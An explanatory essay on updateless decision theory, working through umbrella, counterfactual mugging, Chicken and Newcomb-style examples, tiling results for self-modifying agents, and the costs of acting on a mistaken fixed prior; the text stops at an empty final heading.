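# Updateless decision theory: the risks and gains of acting from a fixed prior

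## What does it mean to act from a fixed prior?

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent judges every action by the probabilities it held at some starting point, whatever it has observed since. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In more familiar theories, the agent revises its probabilities with each observation and then picks the best action by the revised ones. The two procedures usually lead to the same behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour when somebody predicts the agent's choices and treats the agent according to the prediction. In such cases, the updateless agent sometimes accepts a guaranteed loss that most people would refuse.

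A woman decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Before she looks outside, she thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent. That figure is part of her prior, the probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before the observations in question. She also believes that dark clouds appear on 80 percent of rainy mornings and 20 percent of dry ones. When she opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, she conditionalizes, discarding every possibility with a clear sky and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Rain with dark clouds had a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and dry weather with dark clouds had a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Her revised probability of rain is therefore 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent. If the sky had been clear, it would have been about 10 percent.

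Suppose getting soaked lowers her utility by 5 units and carrying the umbrella lowers it by 2. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Under dark clouds, going without the umbrella lowers her expected utility by about 3.2 units, so she takes it. Under a clear sky, going without lowers her expected utility by about 0.5, so she leaves the umbrella at home. Deciding this way makes her an updateful agent.

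She could also have decided before opening the curtains by choosing a policy, a complete plan that gives an action for each observation she might make. With two kinds of sky and two actions, there are four policies. Under her prior, the expected loss is 2 units if she always carries the umbrella, 1.5 if she never does, 2.44 if she carries it only under clear skies, and 1.06 if she carries it only under dark clouds. The last policy is the best, and it is the one she follows by updating.

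The two methods agree because the expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, and what happens to the woman on dark mornings depends only on what she does on dark mornings. She can therefore maximize each term separately. Updating divides a term by the probability of its observation, which doesn't change which action is best. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, states that in normal problems, choosing a policy by the prior and choosing an action after updating yield identical behaviour. So if the woman freezes her prior, fixing at one moment the probabilities she will use to judge all her later choices, she does no better or worse than if she updated.

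### Counterfactual mugging

The equivalence fails once the action planned for one observation changes the payoff after another. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, gave the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), some five months before Dai's post. Omega, an honest being that can work out what anyone would do in any situation, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads. Omega explains the rules and asks for the money. (Nesov had the sides the other way round and a prize of $10,000, which changes the sums but not the puzzle.)

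Before the toss there are two branches, that is, two ways things could go according to the prior, each with probability one half. An agent who would pay loses $100 in one and wins $1,000 in the other:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450

An agent who would refuse gets nothing in either branch. Under the prior, paying is therefore worth $450 more than refusing. After the toss, the agent knows that the coin fell heads, and conditionalizing on this gives the tails branch a probability of zero. The $1,000 no longer affects the calculation, and paying is a loss of $100.

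Nesov set up the game to exclude the obvious outside reasons to pay. An agent who knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party and forfeit a larger sum if it failed to pay, but here the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. It will also never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. Any reason to pay must therefore come from the way the agent reasons, which Omega examined to make its prediction.

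Intuitions about the case are unstable. A wiki entry also titled *Counterfactual mugging* reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose then unpublished "timeless" decision theory had prompted Dai to write. Yudkowsky argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular feature of the environment and often makes such offers. The entry also gives the case for refusing, which is that the agent already knows the other outcome did not happen. Yudkowsky's framing supports paying less than it seems to. If the offers keep coming, somebody who pays today can expect to collect when some later coins land tails, so even a thoroughly updateful agent has a reason to pay. The single offer is the hard case because it lacks that reason.

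In that case, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust*, the two best-known decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news of having taken them would be. Under either theory, the agent first updates on heads and then has no reason to pay. The one exception arises if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, since the agent may then wonder whether it is itself the simulated copy, whose answer decides the payment on tails. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent that takes this possibility seriously can pay under either theory. The standard problem leaves such doubts out.

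The agent's payoff on tails depends on what it would do on heads. This is a cross-branch effect, meaning that what the agent would do in one branch changes the payoff or probability of another. The umbrella problem had no such effect, so the order of updating and choosing made no difference there.

### The two versions of the theory

Dai approached the question as a problem of program design. An agent is a program that receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. A possible world is a larger program that runs the agent somewhere inside it. For each possible output, the agent works out how the worlds it cares about would unfold if it returned that output for this input, and it picks the output with the best weighted average across those worlds. The agent can ignore any world that never presents it with this input and does not depend on its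 output in any other way, because such a world contributes the same amount whatever the agent does. It does not need to set the probability of these worlds to zero and rescale the others.

Dai's treatment of the mugging shows the difference. The agent starts with $100. In the heads world, Omega asks it for the money. In the tails world, Omega never asks, but it computes what the agent would answer on heads. The agent's answer therefore affects the outcome in both worlds, and the calculation must include both. With a prize of $1,000, an agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $1,100 on tails, an average of $550. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both worlds, so paying is better by an average of $450, as before.

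The size of the gap depends on how well Omega predicts. Dai required only that paying make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. Suppose Omega is right with probability r, whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse. Paying then has an expected value of 500r − 50 dollars, and refusing has an expected value of 500(1 − r) dollars. Paying is therefore better when r exceeds 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

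The theory now has a compact statement. Write o for an observation, a for an action, π for a policy, U for utility and E for the expectation according to the prior. An updateful agent that reasons in the evidential way picks the action a that maximizes

E[U | o, a]

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, has the agent pick the action a that maximizes

E[U | π(o) = a]

The updateful formula conditions on the observation having occurred, which removes every world where it did not. In the formula for UDT 1.0, the observation appears only inside "π(o) = a", which means "my policy responds to o with a". The observation identifies which part of the policy the agent is choosing, and every world stays in the average with its original weight.

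Because UDT 1.0 fills in one line at a time, it can go wrong when the best choice for one line depends on the others. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. An experimenter asks an agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. The agent knows these terms throughout, so it should press green twice. But suppose it believes that it presses green on the other occasion with probability q, whatever it does now. Green is then worth 10q dollars and red 5(1 − q). If q is below one third, red is the better choice, so an agent that starts out thinking it is unlikely to press green can end up with $5. This happens only because the two occasions look different to the agent. If the experimenter left out the remark about the second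 time, there would be one observation and so one line to fill in, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

Dai found the flaw himself and repaired it in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. His own example was starker than the one with the buttons. Two copies of an agent, one labelled 1 and the other 2, must each name the letter A or B, and each wins $10 only if their letters differ. Both copies go through the same reasoning, and nothing in that reasoning gives copy 1 a reason to say A that copy 2 does not share. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose the whole policy π that maximizes

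E[U | π]

and then do whatever the policy prescribes for the observation it actually makes. With the buttons, the agent compares four policies worth $10, $5, $0 and $0 and takes the first. With the letters, it finds two equally good policies, "1 says A, 2 says B" and the reverse, and any fixed rule for breaking ties leads both copies to the same one.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally and pointed out that in the second, the calculation that selects the policy does not depend on any input. The agent can therefore perform it once, before it has seen anything, and then look up the policy's entry for each observation.

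UDT 1.1 is a poor description of anything one could build, because it settles the response to every possible observation at once. Two actions and ten possible observations make 1,024 policies, and thirty observations make more than a billion. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible for a powerful agent to settle every response in one computation, so they still find UDT 1.0 worth studying. However, UDT 1.1 is the cleaner standard for what an agent should do, and "updateless agent" normally means an agent that meets this standard by following the policy with the highest expected utility according to its fixed prior.

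### Observing without revising

An updateless agent still uses what it sees, though the name can suggest otherwise. Its policy may contain the instruction "press red if the red light is on, green if the green light is on", and the agent has to look at the light to follow it. It also has to remember, since everything in its memory counts as part of the observation.

Dai gave an example to show that such an agent can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Somebody draws them one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. The agent gives equal weight to every order in which the balls could come out, and it never revises those weights. It uses them to compare policies, each of which is a function from the draws so far to the next prediction. The best policy is to state the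 share of red balls among those remaining, so the agent says 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A conditionalizing agent would state the same probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Martín Soto, a researcher who had worked with Demski on updateless agents, argued over this point in 2024. In an essay that February, Soto had contended that updatelessness leaves most coordination problems unsolved, and he had at times portrayed the updateless agent as scared of information. Yudkowsky rejected that portrayal. He described learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted in that branch. An agent that learns this way never needs to stay ignorant to stay consistent. If anything, the charge better fits an updateful agent. If such an agent hears Omega's terms before it sees the coin, it may do well not to look, because it would agree to pay while ignorant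 and will refuse once it knows.

Soto conceded the definition and that the talk of fear had perhaps been a caricature. He replied that an updateless agent may well decide to make a future action depend on future information if it expects, given its prior, that the dependence will be beneficial. It will not do so if it expects the dependence to be harmful, for instance because others could exploit it. Soto's worry was that letting an action depend on more information helps the agent respond well to its circumstances but also gives others more to exploit, and no rule for balancing the two holds regardless of one's beliefs. Agents with different priors will strike the balance differently, and each has to do so before the information can affect the decision. Yudkowsky is right about what the theory says, but his correction does not resolve this difficulty.

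In the comments on Nesov's post, readers proposed a variation with a second predictor, No-mega, which asks for nothing and pays $1,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. A box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega with its coin. Before the box opens, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of 450(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 1,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, about 31 percent. An agent whose prior gives No-mega a 40 percent probability expects $400 from refusing and $270 from paying, so it adopts the policy of refusing. After the box opens and the agent knows for certain that it contains Omega, it still refuses, because it compares the policies using the original 40 percent. If it had fixed its prior after seeing Omega but before the coin landed, it would have paid.

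If the 40 percent was a careful estimate, the agent followed the better plan and met the less favourable case. But it may have been a guess, made before the agent knew anything about predictors. The agent will keep giving it the same weight either way, so if the prior was bad when the agent fixed it, the agent will keep acting on a bad prior.

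## What does an agent gain by not updating?

An updateless agent runs this risk because of what it gains when others can predict it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates the gain with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One driver, Alice, faces a predictor that foresees perfectly how she would respond to either of its moves. The predictor goes first and makes the move that is best for it given her responses. Alice sees the move and then makes her own.

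Her best result, worth 0, is to dare (drive straight on) while the predictor swerves. If she swerves and the predictor dares, she gets −1. If both swerve, she gets something in between, and if both dare, they crash and she gets −10. The predictor's payoffs follow the same pattern. Alice has four policies to choose from:

| Alice's policy | Predictor's best move | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve whatever it does | Dare | −1 |
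| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares | Dare | −1 |
| Swerve if it swerves, dare if it dares | Swerve | Between −1 and 0 |
| Dare whatever it does | Swerve | 0 |

An updateful Alice waits to see what the predictor does. Once it has dared, swerving gives her −1 and daring gives her −10, so she swerves. The predictor dares because it foresees this. An updateless Alice compares the four policies by her prior, finds that daring regardless is worth 0, and would stick to that policy even if the predictor dared. The predictor foresees this too, so it swerves. The updateless Alice therefore gets one unit more. This is a strategic gain, the expected utility an agent gains because others predict that it will not revise its plan.

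The cross-branch effect works differently here than in counterfactual mugging. In the mugging, paying on heads raises the payoff on tails and leaves the probability of each at one half. In Chicken, Alice's readiness to crash reduces the probability that the predictor dares to zero, so she never has to act on it. The agent in the mugging parts with $100 half the time, whereas Alice's policy costs her nothing, provided that her opponent is the kind she expects. (Against a predictor that dares whatever she does, or another agent that has committed itself as she has, she would crash.)

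How much Alice gains also depends on how accurate the predictor is. Suppose it is right with probability r and acts on its prediction. If Alice would dare regardless, she crashes whenever the predictor is wrong, so her expected payoff is −10(1 − r). If she would swerve when dared, her expected payoff is −r, because she gets −1 when the predictor is right and 0 when it wrongly expects her to dare. Daring regardless is better only if r exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. This is much higher than the 55 percent threshold in the mugging, because carrying out the threat would be ruinous, while keeping the promise means paying only $100.

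Macé and colleagues say the advantage goes to agents that others know are updateless. Alice would gain nothing from being willing to crash if nobody could tell. Demski and colleagues point out that nuclear deterrence has the same structure. A threat to retaliate against every attack can prevent attacks, but an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory can't make the threat credible if retaliating would do it any harm. The other side knows that after an attack, such an agent would expect retaliation to bring only harm.

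### Agents that would not rewrite themselves

An updateful agent that hears of Omega's game before the toss knows that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands heads. It would therefore give up to $450, the whole advantage of paying, for a contract that forced it to pay. An updateless agent would give nothing for the contract, because it will pay anyway. It ranks policies by the same probabilities after the toss as before, so it is dynamically consistent, meaning that it later carries out the plan it adopted earlier.

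Demski and colleagues set out to prove the more general claim that an updateless agent able to rewrite its own program would not want to. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. As far as they knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory.

In their formal model, some of the agent's actions are self-modifications, which force it to give particular responses to particular observations. Each self-modification has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if the self-modification is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the double is the robot pretending to do so. For any policy π that contains self-modifications, eff(π) is the policy that replaces each one with its double and directly specifies the responses it would have forced. This policy produces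 the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification.

The theorem assumes that the world rewards only outward behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[U | π₁] = E[U | π₂]

Under this assumption, an agent may be penalized for walking east, since it could have walked in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because otherwise any agent could be penalized just for leaving itself unmodified.

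For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the proof is short. Take any self-modifying policy π. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifications, applying eff again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By the assumption, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. Every policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equally good counterpart that does not, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the mugging, signing the contract and paying is worth the same as pretending to sign and paying. An updateful agent cannot reason this way about itself because it would not carry out the plan without self-modification. If it only pretends to sign, it will refuse to pay on heads.

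Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles everything in a single maximization, which leaves no later decisions for the agent to trust. They want a theorem consistent with the idea that an agent should be able to trust its later self without being able to predict exactly what that self will do, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle in 2013. UDT 1.0 suits this aim better because the agent chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others.

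However, UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the problem with two buttons, and would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The second theorem rules out such cases by adding an assumption. If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in it, judged on its own, must also be at least as good as the agent's own action. If an agent is about to modify itself, the same policy without the self-modifications is equally good overall, because the outward behaviour is the same. The assumption then implies that pretending to modify itself is at least as good as really doing it. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

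In Demski and colleagues' third theorem, the agent reasons about its later self. The theorem covers only modifications that force a single response to a single later observation and trigger no further modifications. Demski and colleagues assume that forcing the response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then giving it anyway, so forcing it cannot be worth more than the best available pair of a present action and a later response. They also assume that the agent expects at least as much value from "whichever response belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which response that was. Finally, they assume the agent is certain that its later self, choosing alone, will pick that response. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, so it expects to lose nothing by leaving the choice open, even if it doesn't know what the choice will be.

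The agent has to know how good the choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. They consider this almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and present all the theorems as sketches.

Lukas Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example that casts doubt on the assumption that forcing a response is worth the same as choosing it. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Neither side observes anything about the other. Each parent can choose either a program that never pays or an updateless evidential agent that uses that parent's prior. According to both parents' priors, two updateless successors would almost certainly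 act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will choose the updateless kind, but she does not consider her own choice of successor evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor will do.

An updateless successor would treat its own decision to pay as a sign that an updateless counterpart also pays. It would value paying at −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and not paying at about $0, so it would pay. But Alice's choice of successor does not affect whether $10 arrives from Bob's side. If she expects Bob's updateless successor to pay, she expects $5 from deploying the program that never pays and $4 from deploying the updateless agent, so she chooses the program.

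Alice follows evidential decision theory, but she has not observed anything yet, so an agent following UDT 1.0 with her beliefs would reach the same figures. Forcing her successor not to pay is worth $5 to her, while a successor that decided by itself not to pay would leave her expecting about $0. The third theorem assumes that these two values are equal, so Finnveden's example does not contradict it. The example does show that the assumption excludes more than arbitrary punishments. An agent's choice today may be correlated with the choices of agents at a similar stage, while its choice after centuries of development may be correlated with those of quite different agents. Finnveden argues that in such cases the parent wants its successor to benefit the agents the parent was correlated with, and even to look for evidence about who they were.

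Finnveden sets aside cases in which agents predict or observe one another. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, the updateless successor would be a much better choice. The objection weakens the claim that updateless agents would never modify themselves, but it does not affect the gains in Chicken and the mugging, because those depend on a predictor.

### Resolute choice and Meacham's theory

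Philosophers were arguing about whether to stick to a plan long before Dai's post. In 1983 Gregory Kavka described a billionaire who offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the recipient may keep it without drinking. Kavka's rules forbid hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for backing out. By the afternoon, drinking brings nothing but the illness. A person who foresees this will expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something while confident of not doing it.

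According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Edward McClennen and David Gauthier hold that rationality requires drinking the toxin if one did well to adopt the plan to drink it. In their view, known as resolute choice, being rational means following the method of deliberation that best serves one's concerns, and that method sometimes requires an act that does not serve them. *Dynamic Choice* also reports that there is no widespread agreement about the toxin case, and that many who find drinking the toxin absurd count the verdict against the theory.

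Resolute choice explains why an agent should keep to a plan it has made. But in Nesov's version of the mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has no plan to keep to. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Christopher Meacham (2010) proposed a theory that does not require the agent to have made a plan.

Meacham starts from a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so a causal or evidential decision theorist accepts every piece and ends up with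 1 − 10 = −9. If she had been able to bind herself at the start, she could have taken only the first hundred pieces and stayed in Eden with almost a full unit.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame the disaster on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem with more options, so her success there does not excuse what the theory recommends in the original problem. The excuse would work if no decision rule could avoid the disaster without binding, but Meacham constructs a rule that avoids it.

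The rule, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Let ic(w : S) be the initial probability of world w given that the agent follows S, and iu(w) the initial utility of that world. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value of

Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w), summed over all worlds w

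and performs the act that the strategy assigns to its present problem. This is very close to UDT 1.1, although Meacham does not cite Dai. A decision problem, as Meacham defines it, includes the agent's current probabilities, so what the agent has learned still affects which act the strategy prescribes. The theory requires no willpower or foresight and no earlier commitment.

Meacham also asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself. The test case, adapted from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the first box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The second box always contains $1,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find the first box empty and leave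 with $1,000. An agent that takes only the first box, whatever it sees, usually leaves with $1 million. Before seeing the boxes, an evidential decision theorist would therefore rank that agent's rule above evidential decision theory. The evidential version of Meacham's rule recommends taking only the first box, the policy that looked best in advance.

### Planning around one's later self

The same feature leads to a worse recommendation in another of Meacham's cases. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go, as Meacham acknowledges.

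Most people would advise her to stay at home. She would also stay at home under sophisticated choice, in which an agent first predicts what it will do at each later point and then picks the best present action given those predictions. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz remarks that almost everyone finds sophisticated choice more reasonable than the myopic approach, in which an agent ignores later decisions when making each one.

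A sophisticated agent is also dynamically consistent, because it adopts only plans it expects to carry out. In Chicken, it plans to swerve if the predictor dares, and then swerves and gets −1. If it hears of the mugging before the toss, it plans to refuse, and then refuses. If it can buy a binding contract for less than $450, it does, and then pays on heads as planned. Consistency alone is therefore not a reason to be updateless. The updateless agent's advantage is that it can adopt better plans without paying for a contract.

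The dispute is partly about whether those plans were ever open to the sophisticated agent. Schwarz writes that, in the most popular formulation of dynamic consistency, a plan that is choosable at the start must have a continuation that is choosable later. A sophisticated agent can hold that paying on heads was never choosable, just as going to the bar and staying sober was not choosable for the alcoholic. But the comparison is weak, because the alcoholic has a craving she cannot argue away, while the agent in the mugging is held back only by its own view of what it has reason to do.

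Anthony DiGiovanni defends that view in *Against dynamic consistency*, building on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at one time and the same person later as separate decision-makers. They mostly share their values, but they have different evidence, and neither has authority over the other. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and ordinary decision theory explains why. But merely intending that the later self will take one box does not bind it. In everyday life, intentions often work because the later self has its own reasons to comply. Someone who planned to go to the gym still wants to be fit, and someone who promised to keep a secret has a conscience. An agent looking at two transparent boxes full of money has no comparable reason to leave one behind.

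DiGiovanni extends the point to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. In DiGiovanni's example, the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's life as much as the traveller does, meets them there. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, since her child is already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in the city is in the same position as the mother.

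The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes a related objection to resolute choice. Once an option is gone, he argues, an agent should not be concerned that it could have chosen that option earlier. For somebody who knows that the coin landed heads, the $1,000 on tails is gone in this sense. José Luis Bermúdez (2010) describes the problem as a clash between the perspective from which resolute choice seems compelling and the one from which the agent has to act.

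A defender of updatelessness may answer that the agent is choosing a policy, and that paying is the best policy even now. DiGiovanni replies that it is best only according to the prior, which is uncertain about something the agent knows, and that evaluating the policy by the prior assumes updatelessness is correct. Meacham makes the same accusation against critics who ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, these critics have assumed the theory they are defending.

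Both accusations are fair, so neither side can win by appealing to its own standard of reasonableness. Meacham instead judges the theories by their recommendations in particular cases. By that test, Chicken is better evidence for updatelessness than the mugging is. If Alice would dare regardless, she gets 0 against the predictor she expects and never has to justify driving into a crash, whereas the agent in the mugging must justify to itself and its critics giving away $100 in half the cases.

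DiGiovanni allows that it can be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance. This justification requires an earlier self who would have wanted the later one to be bound, and in Nesov's version of the mugging no such earlier self existed. Meacham's theory still applies there, because the initial credences need not be ones the agent ever held. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences the agent actually had, and prefers those it ought to have if it had no evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set of such credences, and the choice of credences can reverse the recommendation, as it did with Omega and No-mega.

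## When does a frozen prior lead to a worse choice than updating?

A bad prior can hurt an updateful agent as much as an updateless one. Suppose rain still falls on 30 percent of mornings, but the woman with the umbrella has a prior of only 1 percent. Dark clouds raise her probability of rain to about 4 percent. She then expects to lose about 0.2 units of utility by going without the umbrella and 2 by carrying it, so she leaves it at home. If she instead chooses a policy before opening the curtains, she chooses never to carry the umbrella. Either way she loses an average of 1.5 units per morning, when she could have lost 1.06. Updating doesn't help her, because it starts from the same prior. Learning from experience doesn't give updating an advantage either, since an updateless policy can reproduce ordinary learning, as in Dai's urn example.

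Demski and colleagues write the sum behind this equivalence as follows:

E[U | φ] = Σ p(o | φ) · E[U | φ, o], summed over all observations o

Here φ is the choice under evaluation, such as carrying the umbrella under dark clouds. For any prior, good or bad, the two methods agree as long as the choice has a negligible effect on the values of other branches and on the probabilities of all branches.

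Dai had approached the same question through axioms in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* (2009), which draws on Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002). Ghirardato gives seven axioms that an agent's preferences satisfy exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization. One of them, Consequentialism, requires an agent that has learned A to rank its options only by their outcomes in cases where A is true. An updateless agent violates this axiom in counterfactual mugging, because after seeing heads it still considers what its policy earns on tails.

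In Dai's other example, agents are unsure where in the world they are. When one of two copies learns that it is copy 1, it doesn't rule out the world that contains copy 2, so its policy for copy 2 can still affect how that world turns out.

Dai added that, since rescaling the weights doesn't affect choices, an agent could just delete the possibilities it has ruled out and leave the other weights alone, so its beliefs would only get weaker. One reader replied that search planners already do this. They spread, say, 10,000 points over a map and remove points as they search without success. If only 1,000 remain, the missing object is probably off the map. An agent that updates and one that keeps a frozen prior therefore differ only in whether they drop the branches they have ruled out.

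Updating drops the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, which is harmless in most of ordinary life. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* reaches a similar conclusion for natural selection, which acts on an organism's whole policy for responding to signals from its environment. The policy with the highest expected reproductive output answers each signal with the action that is best given that signal, so a well-adapted organism behaves as if it updated. This result requires that the response to one signal does not affect what the organism gets after another.

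When there are cross-branch effects, an updateless agent will accept a loss in the branch it has observed for the sake of a gain in another. If the loss is x, the gain is y, and the choice leaves the probabilities alone, it accepts whenever

p(other branch) · y > p(observed branch) · x

An updateful agent never accepts a loss in its own branch for a gain in another, because it has set the other branch's probability to zero. Freezing the prior therefore does worse than updating when the agent makes a sacrifice that is worthwhile according to its prior but not according to accurate probabilities. The prior can be wrong about the branches, or about whether anyone is predicting the agent.

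### A coin of unknown bias

An updateless agent may have good reason to use its evidence even when there are cross-branch effects. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging in which the stakes are $10 and $100. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias, and its prior treats every bias as equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch several demonstration flips before the flip that counts.

The agent's best choice depends on how Omega decides whether to pay out on tails. Omega might make a flip-specific prediction, considering only what the agent would have done after the flips it actually saw. Or Omega might make an averaged prediction, paying the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across all the flips it might have seen.

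Suppose the agent sees ten heads in a row. Under its prior, ten straight heads have a probability of 1/11 and eleven have a probability of 1/12. A policy of paying after ten heads costs $10 with probability 1/12, or about $0.83 on average. With a flip-specific prediction, the policy earns $100 only if ten heads are followed by tails, which has a probability of 1/132, so it gains about $0.76 on average. The agent should therefore refuse. In general, it should pay when the probability of heads given the earlier flips is below 10/11 and refuse when it is above. After nine straight heads, the probability is exactly 10/11, and the policy breaks even.

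With an averaged prediction, the agent should pay after ten heads. This policy now raises the chance of winning $100 by 1/11 whenever the final flip is tails, whatever the demonstration flips were. Under the prior, the final flip lands tails half the time, so the policy earns $100 × 1/2 × 1/11, or about $4.55, on average, at the same average cost of $0.83. Paying remains the better policy however long the run of heads is, so the agent can ignore the demonstration and treat the coin as fair.

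Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should update on a piece of information exactly when Omega takes it into account in its prediction. But to follow this rule, the agent needs reliable beliefs about Omega as well as the coin. Suppose the agent can't tell which kind of prediction Omega makes and gives the averaged kind a probability of q. After n straight heads, paying is better if q exceeds (n − 9)/(5n). This threshold is 2 percent after ten heads and stays below 20 percent however long the run.

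An agent that assigns the averaged kind a 25 percent probability will therefore pay after 98 straight heads, when the probability of another head is 99 percent. If Omega actually makes flip-specific predictions, this policy loses the agent an average of $8.90 in a game that has reached that point. An updateful agent with the same mistaken belief about Omega would lose nothing, because it refuses to pay whenever the final flip is heads. But it would also refuse in the games where paying was the better policy.

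### A predictor that always dares

In the mugging, a mistaken prior costs the agent a few dollars, but in Chicken it can lead to a crash. Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor, which always dares, no matter what Alice would do. Alice can see the predictor's move but not its type. Let p be the probability that she faces the always-daring type.

If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the ordinary predictor swerves and she gets 0, but the predictor that always dares crashes into her and she gets −10, so her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. Daring whatever happens is therefore the better policy only if p is below 1/10.

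An updateful Alice doesn't have to estimate p, the share of always-daring predictors among those she might meet. Once the predictor has dared, swerving is better for her whatever its type, so she always gets −1. An updateless Alice who estimates p at 0.05 expects −0.5 from daring whatever the predictor does, and she commits to that policy. The table shows how she does if the true p differs from her estimate.

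| True p | Dare whatever it does | Swerve if it dares | Result of freezing on "dare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Gains 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Gains 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 | No difference |
| 0.3 | −3 | −1 | Loses 2 |
| 1 | −10 | −1 | Loses 9 |

If the true p is 0.3, freezing at 0.05 costs her 2 units per encounter on average. She expected to gain half a unit.

When the always-daring predictor dares, Alice can tell which type she faces, because an ordinary predictor never dares against somebody who would dare regardless. She knows that her threat has failed and that driving on means a crash. She drives on anyway, because she still judges the policy by her 5 percent prior.

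The crash alone doesn't prove that her prior was bad. If p really is 0.05, a well-informed Alice with this policy crashes in one encounter out of twenty and still does better on average than if she always swerved. Alice also chooses the right policy if she puts p at 0.05 when it is really 0.09, or at 0.3 when it is really 0.8. An inaccurate prior does harm only when her estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

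If Alice puts p too high and commits to swerving, she can lose at most the 1 unit that a threat would have won, but if she puts it too low and commits to daring, she can lose up to 9. The threshold also depends on how reliable the ordinary predictor is. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, readiness to crash is worthwhile only if p is below about 4.8 percent, so Alice should swerve if she puts p at 5 percent.

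### Evidence that the agent planned for

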